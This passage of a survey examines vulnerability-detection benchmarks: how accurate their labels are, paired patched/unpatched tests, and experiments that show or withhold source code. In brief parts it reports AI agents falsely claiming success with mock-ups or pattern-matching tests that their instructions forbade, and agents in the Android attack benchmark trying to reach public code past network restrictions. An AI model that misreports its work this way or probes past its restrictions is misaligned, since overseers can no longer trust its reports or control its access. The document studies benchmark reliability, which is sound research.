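The confirmed share is a minimum, because some of the unresolved labels may also be correct. If VulValidate's decisions are right, between 40.5% and 56.6% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are correct, depending on how many of the unresolved labels are correct. The range is 92.2% to 98.6% for PrimeVul and 55.7% to 89.4% for DiverseVul. DiverseVul's range is so wide that its confirmation rate is a poor estimate of its label accuracy.

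PrimeVul's high rate fits its stricter labelling rules. The 25% accuracy that Ding and colleagues cite for BigVul is below VulValidate's range, but it comes from a small sample and a narrower definition of a vulnerable function.

The audit took about 20 minutes of agent time per function and cost $60,000 in total, or roughly $1.70 per label. Anyone can usually check a decision by replaying the saved experiment, without paying for the agent again.

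### How reliable are the decisions?

An agent's own report of success is weak evidence that it has reproduced a vulnerability. In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used agents to turn CVE records into working demonstrations of vulnerabilities. The agents reported success on 499 of 554 records, but manual checks rejected 187 of the 499. In 94 of the rejected cases, the agents had built a mock-up instead of using the real software, which was unavailable in 42 of the 94. In other rejected cases, the test searched the source code for a pattern instead of carrying out an attack.

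The instructions had forbidden both shortcuts, but an agent assigned to catch them sometimes accepted the excuse that the real project was too complex to build. This is why VulValidate's requirement for logs, traces and a comparison with the original source matters.

Zhang and Chen reviewed 581 of the agent's decisions, chosen at random within each dataset and outcome. Each examined every case without knowing the agent's decision, and then they agreed on a final judgement. They supported 273 of 300 confirmations (91%) and 272 of 281 label corrections (97%). Across the three datasets, support ranged from 90% to 92% for confirmations and from 92.6% to 99% for corrections. Most of the other 36 decisions lacked enough evidence, and the reviewers contradicted 12.

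One confirmation that the review contradicted came from PrimeVul. The fault occurred in a caller before the labelled function received the disputed input, and the reviewers could catch the mistake because the evidence recorded the fault's location. They were less able to catch a trigger the agent had missed, since they worked from the inputs and logs it had saved. They had also helped write the rules they were applying. Nobody repeated the whole audit, so it isn't known how often the agent would reach the same decision.

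The researchers also compared VulValidate's decisions with the labels from two earlier manual audits, by Risse and colleagues and by Croft and colleagues, excluding the functions that VulValidate could not resolve.

| Comparison | Functions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulValidate and Risse and colleagues, BigVul | 92 | 77% | 0.55 |
| VulValidate and Croft and colleagues, BigVul | 63 | 68% | 0.36 |
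| The two human teams, BigVul | 70 | 77% | 0.55 |
| VulValidate and Risse and colleagues, DiverseVul | 87 | 78% | 0.50 |

VulValidate agreed with Risse and colleagues about as well as the two human teams agreed with each other. It agreed less with Croft and colleagues, whose reviewers had accepted labels in unclear cases. In 11 of its 20 disagreements with Croft and colleagues, VulValidate rejected a label that the reviewers had accepted, and in 10 of those it recorded a specific reason, such as a change that affected only whitespace. In the other 9, VulValidate confirmed a label that both human teams had rejected.

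### What "confirmed" does not assert

A confirmed label means only that the agent observed a defect and traced it to the labelled function. Zhang and Chen treat three further claims separately: that the defect is the one in the CVE record, that the patch removes it, and that an attacker can reach it.

This explains most of the disagreement with Risse and colleagues on BigVul. In 17 of the 21 cases, VulValidate confirmed a label they had rejected. For 7 of these functions, they attributed the CVE's bug to another function changed by the same commit. For the other 10, they decided that the commit was not a security fix. Both judgments could be right, since a function can contain a real defect unrelated to the CVE.

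A benchmark that asks the model to name the labelled bug therefore needs more than a confirmed label. The scorer could use the cause and location recorded in VulValidate's evidence, if someone has checked that they match the CVE.

The defect is only a bug, not a vulnerability, unless an attacker can reach it. A harness can pass the function an input that the real program would always block. The agent may also force a failure if the original patch dealt with that failure, but the rules then require separate evidence that an attacker could cause it.

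A corrected label can also be wrong. Testing rules out only the labelled bug, and only under the conditions tested, but the corrected dataset records the whole function as "not vulnerable". An agent that tested the second version of `greet` only for an overflow could pass every check and still label the function "not vulnerable", even though its `printf` call is unsafe. VulValidate did not test the functions originally labelled "not vulnerable", so it would have missed any bugs in them.

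### What correcting the labels does to scores

Zhang and Chen trained five vulnerability detectors on the original labels and scored them against both the original and the corrected labels. They then retrained the detectors on corrected data. The table shows F1 at each step.

| Detector | BigVul, original | BigVul, corrected | BigVul, retrained | DiverseVul, original | DiverseVul, corrected | DiverseVul, retrained |
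|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| LineVul | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| DeepDFA | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Devign | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| ReVeal | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

(Devign is the name of both a detector and a dataset. Here it means the detector.)

Changing the labels without changing the model lowered LineVul's precision on BigVul from 0.907 to 0.467, while its recall barely moved, from 0.81 to 0.82. LineVul still found most of the vulnerable functions, but more than half of its flags were false alarms under the new labels.

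The corrected test set also leaves out unresolved labels and duplicates, so relabelling does not account for the entire drop. When the researchers removed the functions with rejected labels from the corrected test set, LineVul's precision was 0.757. Compared with its precision on the full corrected set, this implies that about 38% of the functions it flagged there had "vulnerable" labels that VulValidate had rejected. LineVul had learned to flag such functions from training data with the same kinds of errors.

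Some measures barely change when the labels are corrected. One is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen vulnerable function higher than a randomly chosen safe one. For LineVul on BigVul, it fell only from 0.965 to 0.960, so a benchmark that reported AUROC alone would have shown almost no sign of the labelling problem.

When scored on corrected labels, four of the five detectors on each dataset had a higher F1 after retraining. LineVul recovered about a quarter of the F1 it had lost on BigVul. But when the researchers left out the functions with rejected labels, the retrained LineVul had an F1 of 0.71, against 0.79 for the original. It had stopped flagging many of the mislabelled functions, but it also missed more of the vulnerable functions, and its recall fell from 0.82 to 0.66. In the same comparison on DiverseVul, four retrained detectors still beat their originals.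 Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

These detectors are specialised models trained on the datasets themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how much a current general-purpose model's score would change. A model that had never learned from BigVul's labels would be less likely to repeat their errors, and correcting the labels could even raise its score.

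### Checking by reading the code and its history

Testers can find some label errors without running any code. Zhang and Chen compared the text of functions across their three datasets, ignoring comments and spacing. Of 25,807 distinct functions labelled "vulnerable", 2,707 (10.5%) also appeared with the label "not vulnerable". A text comparison finds these conflicts easily, but someone still has to determine which label is right.

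A more thorough method is to have an agent read the code and its history. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of software bugs, not only vulnerabilities, from 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. They took a snapshot of each project from 1 January 2025 and collected the bugs its maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. A model searches only the snapshot, so a bug that entered the code in March 2025 would be a false label because the snapshot doesn't contain it.

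The researchers started with 4,763 candidate bugs. They first traced the code changed by each fix back to the snapshot, which left 3,345. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then checked whether each remaining bug was present in the snapshot, with access to the snapshot, the later fix and the full history. It removed another 844, about a quarter of those it examined. After merging duplicates, the researchers had a reference set of 2,457 bugs. Nearly half of the original candidates failed one of the two checks, so assuming that every bug fixed later was already in the snapshot would have produced a very inaccurate benchmark.

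The agent could remove a candidate on only four grounds:

- The condition that sets off the bug arrived after the snapshot.
- The snapshot rejects the input on purpose, and the later commit relaxed that rule.
- The commit added a capability that the project had never promised.
- The code that the commit repaired was not in the snapshot.

The project's history often shows whether the bug was already in the snapshot. For example, if one commit fixes a size comparison in a quota feature, but another added that feature after the snapshot, the snapshot cannot contain the bug. It is harder to decide whether old behaviour was a defect or a deliberate choice. The agent could run the snapshot's code to help it decide, but it did not have to trigger the bug.

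Paina and colleagues' agent kept any candidate it could not disprove because, according to its instructions, a wrongly kept bug adds one bad entry, while a wrongly removed bug is lost for good. VulValidate instead excludes unresolved labels. Keeping unresolved candidates preserves more real bugs but also leaves more false entries in the reference set.

The researchers then audited the finished set twice. GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed all 2,457 entries, this time with instructions to look for reasons to reject them, and rejected 209 (8.5%). The researchers also checked 100 entries by hand without seeing the agent's verdicts. They rejected 12 of these and the agent had rejected 17, but both rejected only 6 of the same entries.

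The agent and the human reviewers gave the same verdict on 83 of the 100 entries. They would have agreed on about 75 by chance, because both accepted most entries. The reported kappa is 0.29, which is low, although kappa tends to be low when one answer is rare. Paina and colleagues decided that neither audit was good enough to determine which entries to delete, so they kept the whole set.

The true error rate is uncertain. The agent rejected 17% of the sample but only 8.5% of the whole set, so the sample may contain unusually many doubtful entries. The agent's audit also used the same model as the original presence check, so it may have repeated some of that check's mistakes. An error rate of 8.5% would limit a perfectly accurate model to a recall of about 91%.

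## What does testing the patched version as well reveal?

Testing the patched version as well shows whether a model's answer depends on the bug or on the rest of the function. A tester gives the model a vulnerable function and, separately, the same function after the commit that fixed it. A model that has found the bug should flag the first version but not the second. Most models give both versions the same answer, and in one comparison 37 of 68 models did no better than a program that ignores the patch.

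### The paired test

Ding and colleagues introduced the test with PrimeVul. They matched vulnerable functions with their patched versions and kept 5,480 pairs in which the two versions share at least 80% of their text. A model can answer each pair in four ways.

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Patched version |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-correct | Flagged | Cleared |
| Both flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
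| Both cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Reversed | Cleared | Flagged |

An ordinary test mixes vulnerable functions with unrelated safe ones. A model can do well on it by learning that certain kinds of code, such as code that parses network traffic, are often vulnerable. *The Semantic Trap* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models take this shortcut. Its test framework pairs vulnerable code with unrelated safe code in one dataset and with the patched version of the same code in another. The shortcut is useless in the second dataset because both versions do the same job.

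Other researchers use the same measure under different names. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* calls the pair-correct share "pairwise accuracy", for instance.

In the first results, GPT-4 got 12.9% of PrimeVul's test pairs right when reasoning step by step, while random guessing got 22.7%. Ding and colleagues concluded that the model was no better than a random guess. However, a simple calculation shows that random guessing is a misleading baseline for the pair-correct metric.

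### What a program that ignores the patch would score

Suppose a program flags any function with probability p, whether vulnerable or patched, and decides on each function independently. It flags both versions with probability p² and clears both with probability (1 − p)². It gets the pair right, flagging the vulnerable version and clearing the patched one, with probability p(1 − p). It is equally likely to get the pair backwards, because that also takes one flag and one clearance.

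| p | Both flagged | Both cleared | Pair-correct | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.67 |

The net score is the pair-correct share minus the reversed share. For this program, called the null model, the two shares are equal for every p, so the net score is zero.

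F1 behaves very differently. Given n pairs, the program flags about pn vulnerable functions and pn patched ones. Its precision is therefore 1/2 and its recall is p, so

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + 2p)

A program that has learned nothing about vulnerabilities can raise its F1 just by answering "vulnerable" more often, up to 2/3 (0.67) when it flags everything.

Pair-correct also depends on p. It peaks at 0.25 for a coin toss and falls towards zero for a program that nearly always gives the same answer. A model that flags most functions can therefore score below a coin toss even if it has some ability. GPT-4, for example, got 73 of 564 pairs correct and 47 reversed, as calculated from Ding and colleagues' percentages. If the patch had no systematic effect on GPT-4's answers, a split at least that uneven would occur only about one time in fifty. So GPT-4 probably detected some of the bugs, though its net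 score was only 0.05.

### How 68 models did

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran the paired test on a much larger scale. They gave seven models the same prompt on six benchmarks: PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs, PairVul, JitVul, SecLLMHolmes and a set of 5,705 C and C++ pairs they pooled from several sources. They used up to 200 pairs from each existing benchmark and 1,000 from the pooled set. They also tested 61 smaller open models on the same 1,000 pairs.

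Each model had to give a verdict first and then justify it. The researchers asked about every function three times and took the majority answer. These are the seven models' results on the pooled set, with shares rounded to three decimals.

| Model | Pair-correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.254 | 0.530 | 0.179 | 0.037 | 0.217 | 0.667 |
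| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 0.533 | 0.271 | 0.019 | 0.158 | 0.628 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.173 | 0.670 | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.126 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.207 | 0.443 | 0.237 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.590 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.111 | 0.819 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.092 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.102 | 0.411 | 0.453 | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.524 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.082 | 0.674 | 0.188 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.608 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 in the table and one of the lowest net scores. Out of 1,000 pairs, it flagged 930 vulnerable functions (111 + 819) and 838 patched ones (819 + 19). Its precision was 930 ÷ 1,768, or 0.526, and its recall was 0.930, which gives an F1 of 0.672. Flagging every function would have given 0.667.

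GPT-5.2 flagged 88.4% of all the functions. A null model that flagged at that rate without regard to the patch would get about 103 pairs right and reverse another 103. GPT-5.2 got 111 right, which is hardly better, but reversed only 19. The patch seldom changed its answer, but in the 130 pairs where it did, 85% of the changes were in the right direction.

The pattern held across benchmarks. Cichoń and Dmitruk calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, across all 42 combinations of seven models and six benchmarks. F1 had a correlation of +0.86 with the both-flagged share and +0.16 with pair-correct. The 95% interval for the second correlation was −0.16 to +0.46, so F1 and pair-correct may be unrelated. GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six benchmarks, but its pair-correct on those five was only 0.08 to 0.12.

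The pair-correct score can mislead too. Qwen3-8B, a small model, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on this measure in the pooled set. But Qwen3-8B also reversed 112 pairs, while Opus reversed 19, which suggests that it got many of its correct pairs by luck. Opus is clearly ahead on the net score.

The study's title criticizes function-level scores in general, but the criticism fits F1 better than accuracy. A model's net score is the share of vulnerable versions it flags minus the share of patched versions it flags. On complete pairs, accuracy is therefore 1/2 plus half the net score. Readers could have seen GPT-5.2's weakness from its accuracy of about 0.546, without any count of pairs. The most important feature of the test is that its safe functions are patched versions of the vulnerable ones.

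Having a second model read each answer and extract the verdict usually made little difference. When Cichoń and Dmitruk tried it, pair-correct changed by a median of 0.001. The exceptions were mainly models whose answers were inconsistent. One modified version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b began with "vulnerable" for nearly every function, but often went on to explain why the function was not vulnerable. Its pair-correct rose from 0.006 to between 0.16 and 0.18 when another model judged the explanations.

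Small differences between models can easily be due to chance, such as a gap of 0.03 in pair-correct on a 200-pair benchmark. Across the six benchmarks, the researchers found a statistically significant difference in only 3 of the 36 pairs of models with neighbouring ranks.

### Why 37 models had a net score near zero

For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval for the net score included zero. All 37 were among the 61 open models, which have between 1.5 and 36 billion parameters. The seven models in the table all scored above zero on the pooled set, although DeepSeek-V3.2 was only slightly above.

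The 37 models failed in different ways. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B flagged only 3% of functions. DeepHat-V1-7B, a model tuned for security work, flagged both versions in 99.3% of pairs and got an F1 of 0.667. Others flagged about half of the functions, but they flagged patched versions about as often as vulnerable ones.

For 64 of the 68 models, the answers for the vulnerable and patched versions matched more often than independent decisions would produce. This explains how random guessing could beat 65 of the models on pair-correct. The models were not guessing at random, but they responded mostly to the text that both versions share.

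For instance, a model might flag a function full of pointer arithmetic whether or not the check is missing. The study doesn't identify which features of the shared text matter.

A net score near zero doesn't prove that a model has no ability. With 1,000 pairs, the interval can extend almost 0.04 on either side, so a small effect could go unnoticed. Many pairs may also be impossible to judge from the function alone, as was true of every vulnerable function that Risse and colleagues confirmed, and a careful reader might give both versions the same answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on these pairs, and recommend building a benchmark from pairs that a reader can judge from the supplied text.

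The prompt may also have lowered some models' scores. It asked for the verdict first, so a model that doesn't reason before answering had to give its verdict before writing any analysis. Of the 15 open models with a net score above 0.05, 14 reason before answering, compared with fewer than half of the 61 overall. But 11 of the 15 also derive from the Qwen family, so reasoning may not be the cause of their higher scores.

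The best open models, two versions of Qwen3.6-27B, had net scores of 0.205 and 0.219, about the same as Grok 4.3. Tuning for security work did not help much, since all seven models tuned this way scored below 0.05.

Most existing benchmarks are older than the models, so some models may have seen the fixes in training. In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) reduced this risk by collecting 263 pairs from Linux and Chromium vulnerabilities disclosed since May 2025. They tested four open language models, all released before then, and two specialised detectors. Most still could not reliably tell the vulnerable version from the patched one.

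Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a system of several agents that got 64% of PrimeVul's test pairs right by first writing a specification of how the code should behave. In the work they reviewed, the best result for a single model given only the function was about 22%. This suggests that at least some of the difficulty lies in how testers ask the question, not in the pairs themselves.

### What a probe of the models' activations found

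As a model processes code, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested whether these activations contain information that the model's verdicts do not reflect. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to distinguish vulnerable versions from patched ones, and always tested it on projects left out of its training data.

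The first comparison, on six open models, measured how often each method gave the vulnerable version a higher score than its patch. Chance is 0.5. The models' own verdicts scored between 0.50 and 0.57, counting ties as half. The probability that a model would answer "yes" when asked directly whether the code was vulnerable did no better, at 0.45 to 0.55. The probe scored 0.81 to 0.82.

Much of the probe's result could come from code length. Patches usually add code, and the patched version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs. A rule that always picks the shorter version as vulnerable would beat the probe while ignoring what the code does.

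The researchers therefore looked at 564 pairs whose two versions differed in length by less than 5%. On these pairs, the probe's median score across 67 models was still 0.78, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used only word frequencies, so length doesn't explain everything the probe detects. But on the 125 pairs where the patch removed code, the probe's median score fell to 0.55, close to chance.

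The probe had apparently learned to recognise the kind of code that patches add. The activations therefore contain a clue about which version is patched, but the models make little use of it in their verdicts. This result doesn't show that the models had located the bug. Ranking two versions is also easier than judging one alone, and the researchers did not test whether changing the activations would change the verdict.

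### Newer models on AWS's Deception Benchmark

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published results for several newer models on its Deception Benchmark, which tests whether a model can distinguish vulnerable code from code that only looks dangerous. AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces the benchmark, which AWS released in September 2026. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* reported the results that month.

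The benchmark has 9,695 scored samples of two kinds:

- In 6,988 samples, the vulnerable and safe versions differ by a subtle fix. For example, a web page may pass a visitor's input to a database, but in a form that the database cannot mistake for a command.
- In the other 2,707, the code stays the same and the deployment decides the label. A server may let an attacker choose which address it contacts, for instance, while a network rule blocks the dangerous addresses.

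AWS generated all of the benchmark's samples instead of taking them from fixing commits. This avoids the usual errors of the changed-function rule, but AWS had to establish the labels itself. Several reviewers examined each label without seeing one another's decisions or the original reasoning. When a dispute remained, AWS moved the sample to an unscored pool rather than relabeling it. The process continued until reviewers contested fewer than 3% of the scored samples.

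People then checked 100 random samples and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. AWS withholds the labels and mixes in 5,127 unscored samples so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. Because the labels are withheld, outsiders cannot audit them.

AWS tested 12 models with two prompts. The direct prompt asks for a classification, and the other asks for proof that an attacker could exploit the code. The table gives results for six of the models. The gap is the share of vulnerable samples flagged minus the share of safe samples flagged, the same calculation as the net score.

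| Model | Direct: safe code flagged | Direct: vulnerabilities missed | Direct: gap | Proof: safe code flagged | Proof: vulnerabilities missed | Proof: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 53 points | 24.9% | 16.8% | 58 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 2.2% | 23 points | 31.8% | 19.2% | 49 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 18 points | 10.1% | 33.6% | 56 points |
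| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 15 points | 10.2% | 44.2% | 46 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 7 points | 58.6% | 23.1% | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 4 points | 32.5% | 16.4% | 51 points |

With the direct prompt, most models flagged nearly everything, as GPT-5.2 did in the paired study. Claude Opus 5 did far better, but progress is uneven, since GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the older GPT-5.4 with either prompt. No model kept both error rates below 10%, which AWS considers necessary for production use. AWS's article mentions GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, but AWS did not test it.

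Changing the prompt to ask Claude Opus 4.8 for proof raised its gap from 4 points to 51. The model could distinguish many of the samples, but the direct prompt did not get it to do so. Cichoń and Dmitruk used a single prompt, so their net scores may also understate what the models can do.

AWS argues that letting an agent try repeatedly would not necessarily close the remaining gap, because no exploit can confirm that code is safe. The caution is reasonable, although AWS tested only single answers and no agents.

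The false-alarm rates also don't apply to ordinary code. AWS tested leading models on each sample, made the easy samples harder and discarded those that stayed easy, so the benchmark concentrates on cases that models get wrong. If those models were older than Claude Opus 5, this selection would also have favoured Opus 5 over them.

Some of the false alarms may be correct descriptions of the code. When a network rule makes a flaw unexploitable, the flaw is still in the source, so a model that reports it is right about the source even though its answer disagrees with the label. These cases could account for a large part of Claude Opus 5's false alarms. Opus 5 flagged 41.5% of the safe samples, and these cases make up 28% of them if their share is the same as in the whole scored set. They are too few to explain why other models flagged more than 90%.

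### When "patched" does not mean safe

The paired test assumes that the first version contains the labelled bug and that the second contains no bug. Either assumption can fail.

A patched function can contain a different vulnerability. Suppose a function `greet` originally had no length check and ended with `printf(buf);`, and the fix added only the check. The unsafe `printf` would be in both versions. A model that reported it in both would be right about the code each time, but the test would count the pair as "both flagged". *From SFT to RL* (2026) has a grader read the model's explanation. If the model reports a different bug in patched code, the grader marks the answer "unknown" instead of wrong.

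The fix may also be in another function, in which case the two versions of the tested function may be equally safe. A model that calls both safe is then right about the code but gets the pair wrong under the benchmark's labels.

Other bugs arise from how several functions interact. Lu and Lagaisse give the example of CVE-2025-37777, where Linux could use memory after releasing it. The fix changed functions in two files so that Linux releases the memory only when nothing else needs the connection. Their benchmark turns each changed function into a separate pair, although a reader would need to see the functions together to understand the bug.

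Some fixes don't work. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) examined 1,646 vulnerabilities for which the US National Vulnerability Database lists more than one patch. In 641 cases an earlier patch was incomplete, and in 119 a patch introduced a new bug. The incomplete fixes are only 2.6% of the 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches in the paper's dataset, but the true share must be higher because the count includes only failures that somebody noticed and recorded.

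*X.js* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages, reports 94 published vulnerabilities whose trigger still worked when run on the version listed as patched. Sometimes the public notice had recorded the wrong version. But two packages, with more than 980,000 and 500,000 weekly downloads, were still vulnerable in their latest releases.

Keeping only pairs in which the vulnerable and patched versions are similar would not reliably exclude incomplete fixes. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) reports that most incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel are small.

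A benchmark can also swap the two labels. Qi and colleagues found 127 records that listed both the commit that introduced the vulnerability and a commit that fixed it, and the database doesn't distinguish the two. If a script mistakes the introducing commit for a fix, it labels the safe version "vulnerable" and the vulnerable one "patched". A model that judges both versions correctly is then scored as having reversed the pair.

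Running the same trigger on both versions, as VulValidate does, catches many of these errors. *P2Patch* (2026), a study of automatic repair, reports results separately for triggers that still work after the official fix. A detection benchmark could treat its pairs the same way.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of the low scores. VulValidate confirmed 92% of PrimeVul's "vulnerable" labels, yet none of the seven models got more than 18% of the PrimeVul pairs right. Missing context and the models' tendency to classify a function by its general appearance are more plausible explanations.

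### When a model only notices the added check

Judging both versions correctly doesn't prove that the model understood the bug. Most patches add code, often a check, so a model could get pairs right by treating functions with more checks as safer. The probe failed on patches that removed code, which shows where such a clue stops working.

A bug in XFS, a Linux file system, shows how a tester could detect this. In CVE-2012-0038, a function read a number called `count` from the disk and used it to decide how much memory to reserve. A large enough number caused an overflow. Qi and colleagues describe two patches. The first rejected any `count` above a maximum, but the function stored `count` as a signed number, so a very large value could turn negative and pass the check. The second patch, 18 days later, made `count` unsigned.

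In the first patch's pair, the supposedly safe version has a new check that does not work. A model that treats the check as working flags only the original and gets the pair right, while a model that detects the sign error flags both versions and fails. In the second patch's pair, both versions have the check and the only relevant difference is the word `unsigned`, so detecting the check does not help tell them apart.

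Testers could report results separately for patches that add a check, patches that remove code and patches that correct an existing check. They could also grade the model's explanations for both the vulnerable and patched versions. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), fewer than 30% of responses had correct reasoning for both versions.

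## What changes when the source code is shown or withheld?

Withholding the source shows how much of its score a model can get without reading the code, which on some benchmarks may be most of it. A classifier given only word counts came close to the best published detector on BigVul, and AI agents attacking Android apps did almost as well without the source as with it. Neither experiment is a clean test. The cleanest test would give one model the same CVE-labelled functions with and without their source, but none of the experiments below does that.

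### The logic of two arms

In the source-visible arm, the model receives the source code. In the source-withheld arm, the tester removes or reduces the code and keeps everything else the same, including the question, the project's name and the scoring. The gain from the source is the source-visible score minus the source-withheld score.

Suppose 50 of 100 functions are labeled "vulnerable". A model matches 80 labels when it reads the functions, and 75 when it sees only the names of the project, file and function. Guessing would match about 50. Since the model can match 75 without any code, matching 80 with the code is weak evidence that it can find bugs by reading.

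A model may use the source code and still give mostly the same answers as it does without it, so a small gain from showing the code doesn't prove that the model didn't use it. The model may also be right about different functions in the two arms, so comparing the results function by function is better than comparing only the totals.

A large gain in label agreement when the source is shown means that the source influenced the answers, but not that the findings are correct. For example, the first version of `greet` is labeled as having an overflow, but its length check prevents it. A model given only the name might call the function safe. Given the code, it might notice `memcpy`, overlook the check and report an overflow. Its answer would then match the label but be wrong about the code.

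Testing a model on both vulnerable and patched versions already controls for what it can guess without the source code. A model that cannot see what the patch changed has an expected net score of zero, so a score clearly above zero shows that the model used the code, though it may have noticed only that a check was added. Withholding the source is more useful for benchmarks that mix vulnerable functions with unrelated safe ones, because names and coding style can reveal the label in those benchmarks.

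### How far word counts go

Risse and colleagues discarded the structure of the code and trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on how often each word occurs in a function. These counts don't record the order of the code. Moving the length check in `greet` below the `memcpy` line would create a real overflow without changing any of them.

Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares the results with those of the best published detector for each dataset. The last column shows the best score a program could get by giving every function the same answer, calculated from the share of "vulnerable" labels in each dataset.

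| Dataset and measure | Best published detector | Word counts only | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, F1 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign, F1 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Devign, accuracy | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The most striking result is the F1 of 0.86 on BigVul. Giving every function the same answer would score far lower, so the vocabulary of a BigVul function is a strong predictor of its label.

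F1 is a poor measure on Devign because flagging every function as vulnerable would score higher than the word-count classifier. Accuracy is more informative, and by that measure the classifier achieved about 70% of the best detector's improvement over always giving the same answer.

On DiverseVul, the classifier based on word counts did barely better than flagging everything as vulnerable. Risse and colleagues suggest that this dataset may contain fewer such clues, but they note that one simple classifier's failure does not prove it.

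The experiment compares different models, so it doesn't show how the published detectors reached their scores. Risse and colleagues acknowledge this, although elsewhere in the paper they call misleading correlations the only plausible explanation. Word counts also keep some information about the bug. A function that calls `strcpy`, which copies text without checking its length, is more likely to have an overflow than one that doesn't, and the classifier can learn this.

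Detectors may rely partly on clues from the project rather than the bug. In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) trained four detectors on Java code and tested them with a random split, which let functions from the same project appear in both the training and test data, and with a stricter split that kept the projects separate. Under the stricter split, UniXcoder's F1 fell from 0.446 to 0.298, and CodeBERT's fell from 0.422 to zero because it flagged no functions as vulnerable.

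### Attacking Android apps with and without the source

In *MOBILECYBENCH*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a matched comparison. They gave five AI agents two hours to attack each of 13 Android apps. In one setting, the attacker had a malicious app on the victim's phone, and in the other, the attacker was a remote user with an ordinary account. One app had no server to attack remotely, so each agent had 25 tasks rather than 26.

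In the source-withheld arm, the agents received only the app's installation file (APK), with its code obfuscated to make it harder to read. In the source-visible arm, they also received the app's source code. To score an attack, the researchers replayed it on a fresh copy of the app and ran hidden checks, such as whether the victim's recorded location had changed, so the score did not depend on a stored label.

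Each agent tried every task twice in each arm, and succeeded if either attempt set off a check.

| Agent's model | App only | With source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16% | 24% |
| All five | 28.8% (36 of 125) | 32.8% (41 of 125) |

The vulnerabilities the agents exploited differed more than the totals did. The agents exploited 12 distinct vulnerabilities without the source code and 17 with it. Ten were exploited in both arms, two only without the source, and seven only with it. Most of the extra successes came from remote attacks, which succeeded on 10 of 60 tasks without the source and 14 with it. Attacks from the victim's phone succeeded on 26 of 65 tasks without the source and 27 with it.

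Agents in the first arm could still read the code in a less convenient form. An APK contains the compiled program, and the agents had jadx, a tool that turns an APK back into approximate source code. The results therefore do not mean that the agents could do without reading the buggy code. For bugs in the server, the agents could also send requests and watch the responses.

The arms differed in more than access to the source code. Agents with the source worked on an unobfuscated app and had unrestricted network access, while agents without it worked on an obfuscated app and had restricted network access. In 15 of the 61 successful runs without the source, the agent tried to look up the app's public code or version information, but the network restrictions blocked these attempts.

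One bug shows why network access matters. CVE-2023-49105, a flaw that let attackers bypass the login of the file-sharing system ownCloud, became public in November 2023. Two agents exploited it, both in runs where they could see the source code. According to the transcripts that Zhang and colleagues audited, GPT-5.6 Sol read the public advisory first. Claude Opus 5 named the CVE without opening an advisory, which suggests that the bug was in its training data.

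Those two successes make up half of the extra remote successes. Without them, the overall difference between the arms would be three tasks out of 125. Zhang and colleagues reran or rescored some attempts, and they caution against treating the comparison as a controlled measure of what the source adds.

### When the grader sees more than the model

Changing whether the model sees the source code tests whether the code contributed to its answer. A tester can also keep the answer fixed and give the grader more evidence, which tests whether the answer is right.

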